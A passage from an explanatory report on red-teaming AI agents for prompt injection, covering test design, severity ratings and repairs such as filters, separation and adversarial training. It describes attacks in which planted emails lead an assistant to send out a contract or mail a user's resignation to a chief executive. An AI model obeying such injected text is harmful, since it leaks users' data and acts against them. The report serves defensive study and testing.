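AgentForger and the Claude for Chrome weakness were mostly in the software around the model. Web security testers know to look for forged requests, and some of their tools do this automatically, but such a tool might not have flagged an agent with approvals switched off as a serious outcome. The FFmpeg flaw is the easiest to find automatically, since ordinary software can compare the version of each component with a list of known flaws. Someone only has to remember to run that scan on an AI application, as they would on any other.

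Features that are safe separately can also leak private information when combined, even without an attacker. Suppose the office assistant can search an employee's private documents, and the company then lets it write meeting notes and send them to everyone who attended. Each feature might pass its own tests. A person who knows that clients attend some of those meetings would ask whether private material could end up in the notes. A tool could easily test for that, but only after someone had written the scenario.

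### Why disclosures don't show how common weaknesses are

A disclosed weakness shows that one product could fail in a particular way at a particular time, but not how often products fail that way, because researchers rarely publish tests that find nothing. Four weaknesses would be alarming if the researchers had examined five products, but fairly reassuring if they had examined five hundred.

The published cases aren't a random sample either. Researchers tend to choose popular products with access to valuable data. Aim Security, Radware and Zenity are security companies and benefit from the attention a striking case brings, which is one reason these weaknesses have memorable names. This affects which findings reach the public, but it doesn't make the findings wrong, and the makers did fix the weaknesses.

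Makers also decide how much to publish. Because Copilot runs as an online service, Microsoft could repair EchoLeak without customers installing anything. Microsoft says it publishes the record for transparency. Three Copilot advisories therefore don't show that Copilot is less secure than a competing product whose maker has published none. Constantin counts four teams that published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. Agents may have become easier to attack, more people may have been testing them, or several teams may simply have finished at about the same time.

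A lack of known misuse is weak evidence too. Radware notes that a ZombieAgent attack ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so a customer's monitoring tools would not record it. OpenAI might have been able to check its logs, but Radware doesn't mention a search for earlier victims in its announcement.

### How testers decide what to look for

Human testers also have blind spots. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create, reuse or evaluate collections of test prompts. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. Some wanted to study jailbreaks that people were already using, while others were filling technical or regulatory gaps. They wrote new prompts, adapted existing collections or drew on people's conversations with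 models.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. All three matter for the office assistant, because prompts that omit them can't test whether emailing a contract was a leak. The interviews were about prompts meant to bring out harmful or unsafe behaviour, and 22 interviews are too few to show how common these habits are among security testers.

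The instructions that testers receive can also affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 examples of red teaming, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words of rules and strategies. Some asked testers to make the AI behave badly in any way they could, while others named a single risk. Time limits also differed, with thirty minutes for some testers and two weeks for others. Not all organisers defined harm in detail, and some left the definition to the testers.

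Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which an AI model replaced the human testers. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for people to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. The attacker, its method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

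Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm led to higher attack success rates than descriptions in between. Short and long instructions worked better than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined the harm were associated with fewer. The researchers saw the same patterns when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

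The result for level of detail is more convincing than those for length, examples and definitions, because the researchers varied the level of detail deliberately. The other three mostly came with the five original templates, so their effects are hard to separate from the templates' other differences. The experiment covered only harmful content and measured the share of attacks that succeeded. A team told exactly which harm to look for might succeed more often and still discover fewer kinds of weakness. No people took part, so the effect on human testers may be different.

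Even so, the experiment is a useful warning about automated testing, because someone at the office assistant's company has to write the tool's objective. "Find leaks" and "make the assistant send a contract to an outside address" are both reasonable, but they could produce quite different reports from the same tool. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the results.

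### Dividing the work

Automation is well suited to large, repetitive work. Few people would type the same message fifty times and carefully record each reply, but a tool can do this overnight, and again after every change to the model or the system instructions. Automation is also cheap, and Microsoft's Copilot exercise showed that it is quick. The savings grow each time a team repeats a test.

People are most useful when the product or the weakness is new. Babo had to notice what a recent fix still allowed, and Zenity's researchers that an old web flaw became much worse when it could be used to create an agent. An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of direct injection, but it had a stated goal and a defined entry point. For a new product, someone first has to work out both.

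A team also needs context to decide what to repair first. A model can assign a severity grade, but the office assistant's developers know that the contract contains a client's unreleased prices and that half the staff have turned off approval requests. Experts can also be wrong about severity, as the argument between Manifold and Anthropic suggests, so it helps to write down the reasons for a rating.

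For most companies, it makes sense for people to review the application's features and permissions, write the security policy and choose the scenarios before running the tools on those scenarios many times. People should read the reported failures and a sample of the passes. When a tester finds something new by hand, the team can add it to the automated tests, which is roughly how NVIDIA describes using garak.

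A fair test of this division would give people, tools and a mixed team the same product and the same budget, and count the weaknesses that an oracle confirmed. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-Red comes fairly close but leaves out the budget. Until there is better evidence, a small company that can afford an expert for only two days should probably have the expert check what the office assistant can read and where it can send things, because tools can already supply hostile prompts cheaply.

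## Turning findings into repairs

Suppose the most serious finding in a red-team report is that a stranger's email made the office assistant send out a dummy contract. The developers have to reproduce the failure, decide how serious it is, choose which part of the application to change, and repeat the test. They should keep the test, because a new model or tool could bring the failure back.

### Reproducing the failure

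The developers restore the test copy to its earlier state, plant the same email and ask for the same summary. The model's behaviour varies, so they repeat this and count how often it sends out the contract, say in 3 of 60 runs. They save the set-up and the log of tool calls so they can tell later whether the repair or some other change affected the result.

In March, OpenAI (2026) set a much higher bar for outsiders who report weaknesses for a reward. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and a reported hijack of an agent has to work at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but a company shouldn't apply it to its own findings, because an attack that works 5 per cent of the time is still dangerous when a stranger can easily send 50 emails.

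Testers also have to confirm that leaked information is real, because someone reading a reply can't easily tell another person's record from one the model made up. Uzonyi (2026) calls this "hallucination–breach ambiguity" in *URGENT*, which describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had exposed other users' data. By Uzonyi's account, the report was eventually reopened, validated and given the top priority rating, with a $2,000 reward. A planted reference code in the dummy contract avoids the ambiguity, because the model can't plausibly have invented it.

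### Rating the severity

Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity scale for AI weaknesses in August of that year. For prompt injection, Microsoft bases the rating on what the attacker gains:

| What the injection lets an attacker do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without any click | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user clicks something | Important |
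| Influence the model's output and nothing more | A content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

How easy the attack is also matters. Microsoft (2026) said in May that severity still depends on real-world impact and exploitability, and that it was not changing its criteria for requiring a fix even though people were finding weaknesses faster.

The theft of the contract would probably be rated critical, since the employee only asked for the usual summary. If the assistant had to ask before sending anything, the same injection might drop to important. If it couldn't send mail at all, the injection could only distort the summary, and Microsoft would treat that as a content issue. That rating seems too low for some cases, because a summary with the wrong bank details for a supplier could cost the company a lot of money even if the assistant leaked nothing.

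The scale also gives little weight to how long an attack lasts. AgentForger needed one click, so it would rate as important, even though it left behind an agent that could keep working for the attacker. OWASP is drafting a scoring system for agents that starts from a conventional severity score, adjusts it for ten factors that make agents riskier, and applies a mitigation factor that lowers the score for existing safeguards. That reduction makes sense only if someone has tested the safeguards.

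### Checking that the agent still works

A repair can stop attacks by making the agent timid. He and colleagues use two measures to detect this, in addition to the attack success rate:

- **Benign utility** is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.

In one experiment, retraining a small Llama model on attacks reduced the number of clean tasks it completed from 39 of 97 to 15. A second method of retraining on the same attacks reduced it to 29. The first method would look better in a report that counted only hijacks, because its worst hijack rate was 15 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the second.

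Measuring benign utility can also fail to reveal the problem. With a filter called PromptGuard, a small Qwen model completed 62 of the 97 clean tasks, two more than with no defence. When the data contained attacks, the model completed 26 per cent of its users' tasks with the filter and 44 per cent without it.

An agent with high utility under attack can still be unsafe. One undefended model completed 97.5 per cent of its users' tasks under a persistent attack, but the attacker succeeded in 70 per cent of the same cases. The most useful single figure would be the share of attacked runs in which the user's task succeeds and the attacker's fails. Developers can calculate it if they keep both results for every run.

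### Choosing where to make the repair

#### Permissions and confirmation

The office assistant's developers could add ordinary code that blocks any attachment addressed to someone outside an approved list. This works however persuasive the hostile email is, because the model doesn't make the decision. But a supplier on the list could be the attacker, or an attacker could take over a supplier's account. The check also doesn't prevent false summaries or deleted files.

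Users can narrow an agent's permissions themselves. OpenAI advises users of the agent in its Atlas browser to keep it logged out of websites when the task doesn't need an account, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to take whatever action is needed. This reduces what an attacker can reach, but it's of limited help when the task requires reading the user's mailbox.

Confirmation steps leave the final decision to a person. OpenAI's agents are designed to ask before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and the company tells users to check what information they are about to share. But an employee who approves thirty routine emails a day may stop reading them. A confirmation request that clearly shows the recipient and attachment is more useful than one that only asks whether to continue.

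#### Separation

Another approach is to separate the part of the system that reads outside text from the part that controls the tools. In CaMeL, the version He and colleagues tested, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. A hostile email can't add "send the contract" to the plan, because the plan was fixed before the second model read the email.

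However, CaMeL can block legitimate tool calls when the plan depends on the data. For example, an assistant must read an employee's routine messages before it can determine how to answer them. Weaker forms of separation only mark outside text or repeat the user's request after it. These defences work only if the model ignores instructions in that text, and attacks that imitate the markers can get past them. One such attack hijacked the small Qwen model 45.7 per cent of the time with marking and 46.2 per cent without.

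#### Filters

A filter checks incoming text and removes anything that looks like an injection. It is fairly easy to add to a rented model, but the filters in this comparison discard the whole flagged item, including anything in it that the user needs.

Filters also do worse when attackers adapt. He and colleagues found that the filter PIGuard reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks to 3.3 per cent. *CoDeL* (2026), which presents a competing way of training agents, tested PIGuard against attacks that adapt to the defence, and its figures imply a success rate of about 42 per cent. The set-ups differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but the 3.3 per cent figure clearly shouldn't be generalised to other attacks.

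#### How the repairs compare

This table gives He and colleagues' results for the small Qwen model on AgentDojo. The attack figures are averages over five fixed attacks.

| Repair | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard filter | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
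| PIGuard filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL separation | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE retraining | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

Retraining looks best on every measure, but He and colleagues developed PIPETTE and chose the comparison. The differences in the last column are small, since each task counts for about one percentage point. On the Llama model, CaMeL and PIPETTE completed the same number of clean tasks.

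The table doesn't include permissions or confirmation steps, which a company can combine with any of these repairs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to reduce the risk and limit the impact. For the stolen contract, the code that sends the mail seems the clear place to start, because a repair there still works when the model fails.

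### How retraining works

Adversarial training retrains the agent on successful attacks. Developers place each attack in the data for an ordinary task and let the agent attempt the task. In He and colleagues' reinforcement-learning version, the agent earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Developers also include tasks without attacks so that the agent doesn't learn to treat all outside data as hostile.

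Supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method, trains the agent to copy the actions it took on a clean version of the task. The agent gets no feedback when it departs from those actions, which may be why this method harmed performance on ordinary tasks more in the first experiments by He and colleagues.

Either way, someone has to be able to change the model. A company that rents one usually has to wait for its supplier to update it, and the new version may behave differently in ways unrelated to security.

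### OpenAI's repair loop for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it uses this method on the Atlas browser agent. An automated attacker proposes a prompt injection and tries it in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they don't see the agent's full reasoning.

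In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, sends the user's resignation to the chief executive, and never writes the reply.

When the internal attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently work. Staff also use the records to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions and the safeguards around it. OpenAI can use attacks seen in real use in the same process. It made the December update because the internal attacker had found a new class of attack, and it released the retrained model to all Atlas users.

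OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so its account shows that the loop can produce a repair but not how well the repair worked. The company said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, and it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and other attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved a sixfold reduction in failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test and a 0.05 per cent failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections. But GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, had also supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training.

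In its technical paper, OpenAI tests whether the improvement extends beyond those attacks. For indirect injection, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks in these tests. This is a large improvement, and OpenAI chose the test material to be hard. Some of the apparent failures may also be grading errors. Even so, the failure rates are far above 0.05 per cent, and the paper calls robustness "far from solved".

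In another test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's replica of the 2025 injection contest and succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. OpenAI left out the safeguards that normally surround the model, so a real product should do better against the same attacks. GPT-5.6 had faced GPT-Red before, though not in these scenarios.

The human attacks from that contest come closer to testing GPT-5.6 against an attacker other than GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them; one apparent success turned out to be a grading mistake. But people had written those attacks for earlier models, and nobody revised them after GPT-5.6 resisted. The training therefore helps against some attacks GPT-Red didn't write, but this test didn't measure what a skilled person could do with a week and access to GPT-5.6.

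In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind showed how much the choice of attacker can matter. They tested several models in 100 simulated scenarios, with AI models writing the attacks. In the main comparison, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario against each of three weaker Gemini models. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, it resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when the attacker used the full budget of 320 attempts.

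A developer who had tested only with the weaker attackers would have seen a perfect score. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model that carried them out might still refuse to steal a contract. The researchers had also turned off the defences outside the model. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should probably not rely on hardening the model alone. They didn't test GPT-5.6, so it is unknown how well it would resist an equally strong attacker from outside OpenAI.

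### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested the seemingly natural approach of choosing the red-teaming tool that finds the most working attacks and training on everything it finds. They used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the small Qwen model on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. They scored each copy by the highest of its three hijack rates.

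| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks breached | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

PISmith breached about twice as many practice tasks as RL-Hammer, but its attacks produced the weaker defence. He et al. think both tools kept reusing a few tricks. Once a tool finds a method that works, it can earn more reward by applying it to other tasks than by looking for a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text rather than the method. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy these features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

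An agent retrained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist only those few tricks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that it is therefore also reasonable to ask a vendor that advertises thousands of successful test attacks how many were really the same one.

To check the explanation, He and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks by method and measured how well the methods in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. Both tools stopped making much progress early in training. This supports the idea that the collections were repetitive, but it less clearly explains why PISmith's collection was worse. Nobody has checked the grading model against human labels, and He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

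The test was small and deliberately hard. Simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen model on all 40 tasks, so 47.5 per cent isn't an estimate of how often a typical task would fail. The gap between 19 and 11 is also not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a simple test that treats the two results as independent.

He and colleagues ran the comparison in four settings, using two models and two training methods. PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of them, but in two of those the gaps were only one and two tasks. In the fourth setting, PISmith's data did better by one task. The study is good evidence that a higher success rate in red teaming doesn't guarantee a better repair, but weak evidence that it usually leads to a worse one.

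### Training on more kinds of attack

PIPETTE, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, gives the attack tool extra credit for successful attacks that use a method it hasn't already found. This tool breached 70.5 per cent of the practice tasks on the Qwen model, slightly more than PISmith. An agent trained on its attacks, with the same reinforcement learning as before, was hijacked on 8 of the 40 test tasks, compared with 19 and 11. A red-teaming tool with a high success rate can therefore still help produce a good defence, as long as its attacks are varied.

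Supervised fine-tuning on the same attacks reduced the figure to one task in 40, but the Llama model then completed 29 clean tasks, down from 39. PIPETTE's own training method is designed to avoid this drop. Before acting, the agent checks whether the data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, the agent also gets feedback on individual parts of its output, so it can learn which step went wrong. With this method, the Llama model completed 40 clean tasks and the Qwen model completed 63, up from 60.

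Attackers that revised their injections up to about 250 times did better than fixed attacks. They hijacked PIPETTE's agents on zero to four of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and the attack. The highest count was on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which had failed on 37 tasks before retraining. On a larger Qwen model, the worst result fell from 28 hijacks to 2, but the agent completed 36 user tasks under that attack, down from 39. For most uses, the added security is worth that loss of usefulness.

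In these tests, He and colleagues used a small model as the attacker, and Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger one would probably succeed more often. The tests also included only one round of attack and retraining, so they didn't check for weaknesses that the retraining might have introduced.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also keeps an updated catalogue of attack methods while collecting training material. *CoDeL* trains the defender against an attacker that changes along with it, and reports success rates of 8.1 and 12.4 per cent for two sets of adaptive attacks that were not used in training. Both sets are built on AgentDojo, where the defender was trained, so it faced new attacks in a familiar environment.

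### Retesting and keeping the test

After the office assistant's developers change the code that sends mail, they should first replay the original email. The attack worked in 5 per cent of runs, so they need about 60 runs without a successful attack to show that the rate has fallen. If the new code is supposed to block every unapproved recipient, they can also test it directly, without needing the attack to work on the model.

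The next step is to attack the repaired version with new injections and look for other ways the contract could leak, as Babo did after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. The developers should also run ordinary tasks with and without attacks, including legitimate requests to send contracts to outsiders. If the assistant now refuses to send one to the company's solicitors, the repair needs more work.

The saved test should contain the whole scenario: the starting mailbox, the employee's request, the security policy and the oracle that checks outgoing mail. Saving only the hostile email is less useful. OpenAI found that attacks GPT-Red developed against one model did not always work on others, so an old email may fail against a new model that is vulnerable to a slightly different email. With the scenario saved, a tool can write new attacks for each version and the oracle can check the results in the same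 way.

If the developers or their supplier retrain the model, they should keep some of the attacks out of the training data. Otherwise the next test would mostly measure how well the model had learned the attacks it was trained on.
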